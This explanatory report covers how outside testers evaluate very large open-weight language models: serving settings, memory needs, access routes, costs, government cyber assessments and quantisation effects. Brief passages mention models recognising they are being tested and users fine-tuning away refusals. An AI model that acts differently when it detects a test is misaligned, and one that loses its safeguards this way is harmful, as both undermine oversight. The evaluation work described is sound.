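# Evaluating open-weight language models that most people cannot run themselves

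## What independent evaluation asks for, and why size gets in the way

An open-weight language model is a text-producing AI system whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they account for nearly all the differences between models. The public can use closed models such as Claude and GPT only through services that their developers control. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that open-weight models range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters. The smallest run on ordinary computers, but the largest need far more memory, so most people who test them use somebody else's machines or a compressed copy.

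Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls a model open source only if its training data and code are released along with its weights. Hardly any well-known model meets that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the standard definition's requirement on training data. Without that data, nobody outside the developer can check whether the questions in a public test were also in the training material.

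### How a request becomes an answer

A model's weights are only files, so a separate program, the inference engine, has to load them and do the arithmetic. Amazon calls vLLM and SGLang the most popular engines for open-weight models, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Another engine, llama.cpp, is common on smaller machines. The instructions in NVIDIA's *llama cpp* follow the usual pattern of building the engine, loading the weights, and then letting other programs send requests through an API, a fixed format for questions and replies.

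Take Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. When text arrives, the engine first puts it into a prompt template, a frame of special markers that separates the user's words from instructions and earlier answers. A tokenizer then cuts the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 of them, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The tokens pass through 93 layers of arithmetic, and at the end every token in the vocabulary has a score $z_i$ for how well it would continue the text. The engine converts the scores into probabilities:

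$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which is set in the request or by whoever runs the engine. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. At $T = 1$, which Moonshot used for its published results, the scores are unchanged. Another setting, top-p, limits which tokens the engine can choose. With top-p at 0.95, the engine keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. It draws one of these at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. Because K3 writes its reasoning before its answer, a parser then splits the output into parts.

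The weights determine the scores for possible next tokens, apart from rounding, and whoever runs the engine chooses the rest. The template, temperature, limits, parser, numerical precision and the engine itself make up the serving configuration. Because the engine draws tokens at random, the same question can get different answers from the same weights on the same machine.

A provider is a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it, and an endpoint is the provider's running service for one model. Moonshot is a provider of K3, and other companies can become providers once they have the files. Routers, such as OpenRouter, pass each request to one of several providers. Providers and routers all look much alike to the person sending a request, who supplies an address, a key, a model name and a prompt in each case.

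A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a program, also need a harness, the software that gives the model tools and returns their results. The choice of harness can change the score slightly. On Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, K3 scored 72.9 with the company's own harness and 73.7 with Claude Code, a competitor's.

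### Three things "independent" can mean

People may call an evaluation independent because the tester chose the tests, because the tester rather than the developer controlled the run, or because the tester can show that the model tested was the released one. An evaluation is fully independent only if it meets all three conditions, and many published results meet only one or two.

The choice of tests matters even when everyone is honest. Amazon (2026) released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Amazon reports scores of 74.2 for Ergo and 77.9 for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark with a public leaderboard. Amazon also built a benchmark from tasks in its own businesses, and in the software-engineering results it published from that benchmark, Ergo leads 65.4 to 58.6. Amazon argues that these tasks are the most objective measure because it kept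 their data out of training. That is a real advantage over public questions, but Amazon also picked the tasks, and an outsider can't tell whether Ergo leads because the test is cleaner or because the selection happens to suit it. An outside tester who writes new tasks and keeps them private gets the same protection from leaks without the conflict of interest.

Controlling the run means choosing the settings, harness, hardware and grading. For the SWE-Marathon benchmark, Moonshot used a branch of the tasks that predated the final version and was recalibrated for a different type of graphics processor (GPU). In the same comparison, Claude Fable 5 fell back to a substitute on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. None of this is improper, and Moonshot discloses it in footnotes, but the table of scores alone doesn't show it. The table also includes results from outside testers such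 as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, so one column can mix their results with Moonshot's own. When a second company publishes a score, that doesn't mean it ran the test again. NVIDIA's own model card lists K3's 67.5 on DeepSWE but labels it "partner-reported".

Identity is the easiest of the three to overlook. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) recounts how the programmer Simon Willison sent K3.1 Pro the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" on 23 October 2026. Willison chose the test, set the reasoning effort and judged the drawing, but the request went to Moonshot's own endpoint. Artificial Analysis had already given the model 55 on its index of general ability, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so neither result could be about the released model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported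 that the files came out in early November, and they probably do hold the model that Willison and Artificial Analysis had tested. But a developer can change a model between testing and release. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks before it put the weights online, which raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores. Any score from before that extra training was measured on different weights from the ones Mistral released.

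With downloadable weights, a tester can in principle meet all three demands at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants permission "free of charge, to any person" who obtains a copy of the weights, configuration files and inference code. Someone with a copy on their own machine can write any test they like and fix every setting. They can confirm which model they have by comparing its files' checksums, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, with those of the official files. The copy also stays the same when the developer updates its hosted service, so another tester can repeat the work a year later. A closed model lets testers write their own tests but allows very little of the rest.

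Even a tester who has the official weights must still decide which software to run them with. A user of K3's page on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights, found that the released code could not load the released weights. According to *Fix A_log loading via checkpoint-side slice instead of resizing the model parameter*, the code made room for 96 values of one parameter where the files hold 128, and loading stopped with an error. One proposed repair enlarges the space in the code, and the other trims the stored values.

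### How much memory the weights need

The arithmetic is simple. Multiply the number of parameters by the bits that each one takes, and divide by eight to get bytes. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits:

$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 4}{8} = 1.4 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 1.4\ \text{TB}$$

The actual files total about 1.56 TB, according to a user's hardware notes on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. Part of the difference comes from components that Moonshot keeps at 16 bits. The 4-bit format also adds a small scaling factor to each block of 32 weights, which alone brings the total to about 1.49 TB. At 16 bits throughout, K3 would need 5.6 TB.

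Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, can change a model's behaviour. But Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the 1.56 TB version is the official model rather than someone else's compressed copy.

Amazon published Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters at three precisions, so we can check the rule against their sizes. TrustList's *Ergo launch*, an entry in a software directory, lists 626 GB at 4 bits, 1.17 TB at 8 bits and 2.22 TB at 16 bits. The rule predicts 550 GB, 1.1 TB and 2.2 TB. It is slightly low each time, most clearly at 4 bits, as it is for K3.

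K3 needs memory for more than the 104 billion active parameters that descriptions of it often mention. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly all its layers contain 896 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component selects 16 of them for each token. Two more experts process every token. Only about 3.7% of the parameters are used to compute any one token, and since the work is roughly two operations per active parameter, this cuts the computation about 27-fold. But the next token may need a different 16 experts in every layer, and the engine can't determine which ones until it reaches that layer, so all 896 must remain accessible.

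The engine could fetch experts from a disk as it needs them, but this would be slow. At 4 bits each, the 104 billion parameters needed for a single token take up 52 GB, and a fast solid-state drive that reads 10 GB a second would need about five seconds to supply them. An answer of 10,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a model that reasons at length, would take about 14 hours. Keeping in memory the parameters that every token uses would shorten this, but hardly enough to get through a benchmark with hundreds of tasks.

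The same pattern appears in models small enough to measure at home. *Gemma 4 Day-1 Inference on NVIDIA DGX Spark*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, lists 16-bit file sizes for two of Google's Gemma 4 models. One uses all of its 31 billion parameters for every token and takes about 62 GB. The other, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters per token, so it does about an eighth as much computation as the first, but it still takes 49 GB.

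### Which machines are large enough

An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 GB of memory, so it would take about fifty 32 GB laptops to hold K3's files. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop machine for this kind of work, comes with 64 or 128 GB, less than a tenth of what K3 needs. A workstation with a terabyte of memory would not have enough either.

A server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs is big enough to run K3. Each GPU has 288 GB of memory, about 2.3 TB in all, which leaves about 0.7 TB after loading the weights. The engine needs that space to store intermediate results for every token of every conversation in progress, and K3 accepts up to a million tokens at a time. A server with eight of the earlier B200 GPUs can't hold the model, and vLLM's minimum is sixteen, according to the user's notes.

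K3 and K3.1 Pro, which have the same number of parameters, are the largest open-weight models as of December 2026. The table compares K3.1 Pro with two other recent large releases and a small one. The memory figures come from the 4-bit rule, so they are slightly lower than the real file sizes.

| Model | Weights released | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
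| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | Server with eight B300 GPUs |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | Any recent eight-GPU server |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Any recent eight-GPU server |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | One 24 GB graphics card |

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, would rank second by size if its weights were open. Alibaba released the weights of earlier Qwen flagships but has kept this model's closed, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

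The model in the last row of the table, Qwen4-35B-A3B, is small enough to avoid this difficulty. Once quantised, it runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026) in *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑*. Raschka, in *Blog and Notes*, reports running it on a DGX Spark on the day of its release. Anyone with similar hardware can meet all three demands for a small model.

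However, a small model cannot substitute for a large one. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best model able to run on a single GPU scored 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Larger open-weight models are also closer to the closed frontier, at least among the newest releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores, and found a lag of 93 days for K3.1 Pro and 177 for Ergo. The open models whose results matter most are therefore the ones the fewest people can check on their own hardware.

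### Two questions to ask of any result

A tester without such a server has to reach the model through a provider's serving configuration or use a copy that someone has compressed further, so the result may reflect how the model was served rather than the model itself. An example on K3's model card shows how easily the two get confused. K3 lists five numbers in its reasoning and gives the user three of them, and the user then asks for the other two. K3 can answer only if the tester's software sends the earlier reasoning back with the new question. If the software drops it, K3 may well make up two numbers, and the model will look forgetful or dishonest in the transcript even though the fault is in a few lines of the tester's code.

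The other question is whether the test measures what users mean by a model's character: its stable tendencies in tone, judgement, values and manner, as distinct from its success at tasks. Moonshot's card for K3 reports 45 benchmarks of reasoning, coding, agent work and vision, none of which measures character. Mozilla says K3 trails the closed models in conversational polish, but the evidence it gives is Moonshot's own admission. Even if a tester reproduced all 45 scores with the official files, the results would not show a prospective user what K3 is like to talk to.

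## Choosing how to get access to the model

A tester can use a very large open-weight model through the developer's API, through a third-party provider, on rented GPUs, or on shared research computers, or can rely on an organisation that has already run it. A compressed copy can run at home, but compression changes the model.

| Route | What the tester controls | What the tester can observe | Repeating the test a year later | Cost |
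|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Prompts and some settings | Text, sometimes the probabilities of a few top tokens | Only if the developer still serves the same version | From cents to a few dollars per million tokens |
| Third-party provider | Prompts, some settings, choice of provider | Text, sometimes the probabilities of a few top tokens | Only if a provider still serves it the same way | Similar to the developer's API |
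| Rented GPUs | Everything except the hardware | Text, all token probabilities, internal activations | Yes, from saved files and settings | An hourly fee for each GPU, busy or idle |
| Shared research computers | Most of the software, within the centre's rules | Text, all token probabilities, internal activations | Yes, with a new grant of computing time | Usually free for approved projects |
| Another organisation's results | Nothing | Whatever it publishes | Only if it publishes its methods | Free |

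Most people start with the developer's API, which requires only an account and a payment card. The developer decides how to serve the model and when to replace it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. According to DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai now automatically sends requests for GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 on its subscription plans. Someone who tested GLM-5.2 on one of these plans in June and repeated the test in September would have been testing GLM-5.3 the second time.

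A third-party provider may keep an older model running after its developer stops offering it, and if one provider withdraws it, another may still have it. But the tester can't inspect the provider's serving configuration. The research group Epoch AI found that the choice of provider was one of the largest sources of variation in open models' scores.

Renting GPUs removes that uncertainty. The tester downloads the official files to a cloud company's server, starts an inference engine and sends requests to their own endpoint. If they save the files and record the engine version and settings, they can rebuild the same endpoint later on another company's machines.

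Universities and national computing centres offer much the same control to researchers whose projects they approve. The tester spends more time than money, first on the application and then in a queue, because these machines run jobs in turn and stop them at a time limit. This suits a long list of prepared prompts better than a conversation. The machines also need enough memory. Five servers with four 80 GB GPUs each would hold Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of files with almost no working space, so a tester would need at least six such servers, with a fast network between them.

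Relying on somebody else's run is free, and for some questions it is the sensible choice. For example, the security company Irregular tested K3 on its own installation and published the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. But organisations with the means to run such models test what worries them or their clients, which is often hacking, so their results include little about K3's manner or judgement.

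A tester can use more than one route. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, a testing program that works with most of them. UK AISI's *Model Providers* lists support for developers' APIs, cloud companies, third-party hosts of open models, and engines such as vLLM and SGLang on the tester's own server. A tester can therefore develop a test cheaply through an API and later run it on rented GPUs.

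### Which studies need the weights

An API returns text and, in some cases, the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Those probabilities can save a lot of repetition. Suppose a model has to choose between answers A and B, and it picks A half the time. A tester who asks 100 times and counts the As gets an estimate with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

so the count could easily be 5 or 10 percentage points off. The probability of the token "A" gives the figure from a single request. Unfortunately this works less well for models such as K3 that reason before they answer. By the time the model reaches its answer, the probability of "A" depends on the reasoning it has just written, and another attempt may produce different reasoning. The tester still has to ask many times.

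Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, uses activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes and passes on. Ordinary APIs do not return them. With activations, a researcher can look for signs that a model has recognised a test even when nothing in its text mentions one. According to Moonshot AI, K3's layers work with 7,168 numbers per token. Saving these numbers after each of the 93 layers, at 16 bits per number, takes about 1.3 MB per token, or 13 GB for an answer of 10,000 tokens. The researcher also needs software that exposes activations, and this software may run more slowly than an engine built for serving. Inspect supports two such tools, TransformerLens and nnterp, and UK AISI lists both under local models.

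Fine-tuning studies change the weights through further training. They matter for safety because anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals, so a tester who wants to know the worst that a released model can do has to modify it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used only prompts to test whether GLM-5.2 would help with dangerous requests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed.

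Fine-tuning can take far more memory than running the model. A common method of training all the weights uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, the direction in which to change each one, and running averages of past changes. For K3 that is about 45 TB, or twenty servers with eight B300 GPUs each. Most outside researchers would instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, so customers don't need a server, but the company sees their training examples.

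Exact replication needs the weights too, along with a full record of how the model was run and scored. Epoch AI notes that even the way an engine divides a model among several GPUs has a small, measurable effect on results. Larger differences can appear between careful testers. In its July report, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. A joint report by CAISI and UK AISI later that month gave it 24%. The gap is small, but without the full settings for both runs, an outsider can't tell whether it comes from the software, the scoring or chance.

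Most other evaluations use only the text the model produces. These include ordinary benchmarks, tasks where the model uses tools, questions about its values, and conversations that the tester reads and judges. Having the weights helps to show which model produced the answers, but it doesn't change the test. If the goal is to learn what customers of a particular service receive, that service is the right thing to test, however it is configured.

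### Who sees the test questions

Whoever runs the endpoint receives the text of every question and may store it. If the developer runs it, private test questions go to the company with the most to gain from a high score. The tester can keep the answer key private, but the developer could still train its next model on the questions and its own answers to them. A contract can forbid this, though the tester would struggle to check that the developer complied.

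Developers' APIs are the natural reference for how a model should perform. However, Epoch AI says they often offer weaker data-security guarantees than third-party providers do, and gives this as a reason to avoid developers' APIs for private benchmarks. Using a third-party provider keeps the questions from the developer but reveals them to the provider, and to the router if the tester uses one. On rented GPUs, the questions go only to software that the tester installed. The cloud company owns the machine and could in principle look inside it, but it doesn't receive the questions as part of its service.

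A model can lag further behind its competitors on private tests than on public ones. CAISI (2026) compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as models two months older. On CAISI's own selection, which included private tests, it performed like a model from eight months earlier. V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by five points (74% to 79%) on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and by 16 points (44% to 60%) on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published.

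This fits the suspicion that public questions had leaked into V4 Pro's training, but doesn't prove it, because V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by an estimated 14 points on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI has made public. CAISI's tests may demand skills that DeepSeek's model lacks. Keeping questions private is worthwhile even when a leak may not have happened, because it removes one possible explanation for a high score.

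Comparisons with closed models make it harder to keep test tasks secret. CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers, but it could reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only through cloud APIs. To compare them on PortBench, it had to send its private tasks to machines it did not control. Similarly, the ARC Prize Foundation calls one of its sets of reasoning puzzles "semi-private" because some outside parties may have seen the tasks. A tester who wants to keep questions fully secret can use them only on models they run themselves. One compromise is to write two sets of similar difficulty and send only one to outside services.

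### Eleven days without Kimi K3's weights

Even a tester with a suitable server has to wait for the files. Moonshot opened K3's API on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* promised the full weights by 27 July. The company said it was using the time to work out technical details with the companies and programmers who would serve the model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026) reported on 27 July that the files were due that day. For those eleven days, the public could test K3 only through Moonshot's service, and nobody outside Moonshot and its partners could compare that service with the weights.

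The first government results came out during the gap, on 23 July, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes say they ran only some of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3’s hosting setup", but they don't name the host. They based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, and gave it a wider margin of error than the other models' estimates. They also had K3 attack a simulated company network ten times. K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps and finished the whole attack once, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

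The small number of tasks probably didn't affect the main conclusion. K3 never achieved ExploitBench's most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, whereas the strongest models managed it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Zero successes in 41 attempts make a true success rate much above 7% unlikely. However, more tasks would not have shown whether the weights Moonshot released four days later were the same as those tested.

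Other developers have left similar gaps. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would release the weights two weeks later, after what DataNorth describes as safety evaluation and hardening. In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the AI governance researcher Gabriel Wagner says this appears to be the first time a Chinese lab has publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. If the hardening involved more training, test results from those two weeks, like the early scores for Mistral Large 4, don't apply to the released weights.

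When a developer opens an API before publishing the weights, the delay gives outsiders a last chance to find a danger while the developer can still cancel the release. Once the weights are published, the developer can't take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. An evaluator who tests the model during the delay can label the result as provisional and repeat part of the test on the weights later.

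### How the professional evaluators do it

CAISI has described its method in the most detail. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers with H200, B200 and B300 GPUs, using Z.ai's recommended settings. It did not use Z.ai's API or any third-party provider. It chose the 8-bit version over the 16-bit one because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version to users. CAISI then ran two public benchmarks to confirm that it could reproduce Z.ai's scores. It had used much the same procedure for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, with H200 and B200 GPUs and one benchmark.

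Such a check should reveal a badly broken installation but is less likely to reveal a small fault. One of the two benchmarks for GLM-5.2 was GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and CAISI's score of 91.4% has a standard error of 2 points. A fault that lowered the score by two or three points could go unnoticed. CAISI also still relied on the developer's advice, even though it ran the weights itself. On mathematics tests, it used a special prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

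CAISI warns that testing a model through an API might give different results from testing a self-hosted copy, particularly for security and safeguards. Providers can add filters that block requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited K3, cautions that some of its figures on refusals and knowledge reflect the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. CAISI added no filters to the open-weight models because people running their own copies would use them that way. Its safeguard results therefore apply to self-hosted copies, and customers of a filtered service may see more refusals.

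In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, UK AISI says it didn't use the developers' own services for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it doesn't say whether it used other providers or its own servers. It planned to test K3 on the same basis once the weights were out. It also cautions that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to find the prompts and settings that suited them best. Testers would need to make that effort to find out how dangerous a model could become, but it matters less when comparing models under the same conditions.

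Both institutes have since tested newer models. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI (which it now calls CAISSI), has published an assessment of GLM-5.3. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

Epoch AI wants to test new models as soon as they appear, which is when providers are most likely to have bugs. It tries third-party APIs until one reproduces scores that are already known. Epoch describes this as laborious and costly, and as one of the main reasons evaluations of open models take so long. If the developer's published score is too high, this method may also lead a tester to reject providers that run the model correctly. Running the model on rented GPUs gives a reference score that doesn't depend on the developer's figure.

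### What access costs

APIs charge by the token. In May, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million tokens of output for V4 Pro. Recently processed input still in its servers' cache cost 1.45 cents per million tokens. This low rate matters because a model working through a long task processes its earlier steps repeatedly. UK AISI estimated in July that a 100-million-token attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Even at May's cached rate, 100 million tokens would have cost $1.45, so DeepSeek had presumably cut its prices by July.

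Cloud companies charge for each GPU by the hour instead. Their rates vary with the type of GPU, the company and the length of the contract, so a tester should check the company's current price list. The examples here assume $6 per GPU-hour, which is a round number and not a quoted price. At that rate, the eight B300 GPUs that can hold K3 cost $48 an hour, $384 for an eight-hour day and about $8,100 for a full week of continuous use. K3 needs sixteen B200 GPUs, which would double the bill at the same hourly rate.

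Setting up takes some of that time. K3's files take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second, which would cost $166 if the GPUs sat idle meanwhile. At ten gigabits per second, the download takes about 20 minutes. Downloading the files to rented storage before starting the GPUs costs even less.

Whether renting costs more than an API depends mostly on how busy the server is. If $n$ GPUs each cost $p$ dollars an hour and together produce $r$ tokens a second, then a million tokens cost

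$$\frac{n \times p}{3600 \times r} \times 10^6\ \text{dollars}$$

If the model writes 50 tokens a second in a single conversation, eight GPUs at $6 an hour each cost $267 per million tokens, nearly eighty times DeepSeek's price for output. If the engine could handle 80 conversations at once at the same speed, the cost would fall to $3.33, slightly below DeepSeek's price. Real engines slow down somewhat as they take on more work, but the difference remains very large. Someone testing a model by hand also spends several minutes reading each answer, and pays $48 an hour while the server sits idle.

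So rented GPUs suit a large set of prompts prepared in advance, and APIs suit exploration. Buying hardware makes even less sense unless it will be in constant use. Lambda, a cloud company that rents out GPUs and so has an interest in this comparison, says in *GLM 5.2* that a system able to run the uncompressed GLM-5.2 costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $48 an hour, $300,000 would pay for about 260 days of continuous rental.

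### Does renting open evaluation to everyone?

There is a good case that open weights help outside evaluators even when most people cannot run the model themselves. CAISI ran its tests on cloud servers rather than a government supercomputer, using weights that were available to anyone. Irregular, a private company, ran the largest open-weight model available at the time. A day with the full official model, which nobody can buy for a closed model, costs a few hundred dollars. That is a lot for a hobbyist, but a newspaper or a small research grant could cover it.

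For testers who rent GPUs, the rental fee is a smaller problem than setting up the model. They have to pick an engine version that supports the model, divide the weights among the GPUs, apply the right template and notice when something has gone wrong. Every hour spent on this costs as much as an hour of testing. Mistakes are also hard to recognise, since a badly configured model often still writes fluent text. Epoch AI says that access problems slow down hobbyists and academics in particular. Methods for detecting compression or faults in a provider's service need a correctly configured copy of the model to compare against, which these testers lack.

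The reply seems right about large evaluations but too pessimistic about small ones. A tester can develop the questions through an API, run only a few hundred of the most important ones on the official weights in a single day on rented GPUs, and check whether the answers agree. This still takes someone who can operate an inference engine, but borrowing such a person for a day may be easier than employing one for a year.

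Some AI safety researchers would like a shared organisation to do this work. It would keep the official files of important models and serve each in a fixed, published configuration, so that researchers who asked for the same model a year apart would get the same thing. It could offer token probabilities and activations as well as text. A partial precedent is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic project set up to give researchers remote access to the internals of large open models.

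A shared service would also help with the cost, because many researchers could keep a server busy where one would leave it idle. But somebody would have to pay to keep old models available long after most people had stopped using them. The service's operator could also see users' private questions, as any other provider could. And a mistake in a template or setting would affect every study that relied on the service, whereas separate installations might have produced different results and exposed the fault. Somebody would still need to rent a server occasionally to check the service's results.

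## Testing a compressed copy on one's own hardware

A tester who doesn't want to rent a server can make the model fit on a machine they own. They can store the weights in fewer bits, leave most of them on disk, limit how much text the engine keeps in memory, or use a smaller model trained to imitate the large one. People often combine these methods and still report the result under the original model's name.

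### How much of the original remains

Quantisation keeps the model's structure and all its parameters but rounds their values. How closely the result matches the released model depends on the number of bits and the rounding method.

An engine that streams the official weights from disk does the same calculation as the official model, only much more slowly. But most streaming projects also compress the weights. The programmer vforno, in *Show HN*, describes Colibrì, an engine that runs the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 on a laptop with 25 GB of memory. Colibrì keeps in memory the 17 billion parameters that every token needs and reads the selected experts from disk. The 1.5 TB in the title of Ferreira (2026), *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, is GLM-5.2's size at 16 bits, but the laptop ran a 4-bit conversion of about 370 GB. The download page for a later conversion,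 *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)*, warns that it is "not the official checkpoint".

Some projects also skip part of the calculation. In March, Willison described a setup by Dan Woods that streamed a 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on a laptop. Woods cut the number of experts used per token from the usual 10 to 4, so the setup would not run the model as Alibaba trained it even if the weights were perfectly preserved.

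Shortening the context saves working memory without changing the weights. Answers to short questions stay the same, but the model cannot use any text that falls outside the limit.

A distilled model is a separate model from the one whose output it was trained on. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, while DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B has about 7 billion. DeepSeek made the smaller model by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on text that R1 generated, so none of its weights come from R1. If a tester shortens the name to "DeepSeek R1", readers will attribute the results to a model nearly a hundred times larger that the tester never ran.

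### From a rounded weight to a different answer

The simplest kind of quantisation replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of a step size $s$:

$$\hat{w} = s \times \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

A 4-bit weight can take 16 different values, a 2-bit weight only four. Engines usually keep a separate step size for each small group of weights, often 32 or 128, so that one large weight doesn't make the rounding coarser across the whole model.

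Suppose the last layer of a tiny model receives the numbers 2, 1 and 3, and multiplies them by weights to score two possible next tokens:

$$\text{Yes: } 2(0.54) + 1(0.31) + 3(0.44) = 2.71$$

$$\text{No: } 2(0.47) + 1(0.36) + 3(0.46) = 2.68$$

"Yes" leads by 0.03. Now round every weight to the nearest tenth:

$$\text{Yes: } 2(0.5) + 1(0.3) + 3(0.4) = 2.5$$

$$\text{No: } 2(0.5) + 1(0.4) + 3(0.5) = 2.9$$

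No weight changed by more than 0.05, but "No" is now the more likely answer. At temperature 0, where the engine always picks the top token, it now always answers "No" instead of "Yes". At temperature 1, if these are the only two options, the chance of "Yes" falls from 51% to 40%.

The engine then adds "No" to the text and computes the next token. The model will probably go on to give reasons for "No", and every later token depends on a token that the original model would have been less likely to choose. In a real model, small errors arise in every layer and partly cancel out, so most tokens stay the same. If "Yes" had led by 3 instead of 0.03, this rounding would not have changed which token came first.

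### Which answers change

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that compression can change many of a model's answers while hardly changing its accuracy. They compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with compressed copies and counted flips, answers that went from right to wrong or wrong to right. Across seven tasks, six quantisation methods changed accuracy by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one method, which used 8-bit weights, caused hardly any flips.

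The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer can change to another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the model's top two options, which tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so rounding changes wrong answers more often. In Llama 2 70B, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

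If a model gets 650 of 1,000 questions right, then at these rates its compressed copy would lose about 33 of those right answers and change about 46 of the wrong ones. If half of those 46 became right, the copy would gain 23 right answers and score 64% instead of 65%. A reader who saw only the published scores would think almost nothing had changed, even though about 56 answers had switched between right and wrong.

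*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) confirms that compression mostly changes answers the original model was unsure of. The paper covers two models that choose between set options. Before compression, one of them, Clef-flash, gave its top option less than 70% probability on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for 86% of the changed answers in one 4-bit copy and 90% in another, and for 98% and 100% in two 8-bit copies. Confident answers rarely changed. One 4-bit copy changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original had been at least 90% confident.

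This matters more for testing a model's character than for testing its arithmetic. Tests of values often use dilemmas with no obvious answer, and tests of refusals often use requests near the boundary of what the model will accept. The original model is likely to be least sure of its answers to these questions, so a compressed copy is likely to be least reliable as a substitute on them. None of these experiments measured that directly, but it follows from the same mechanism.

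### Reasoning gets longer

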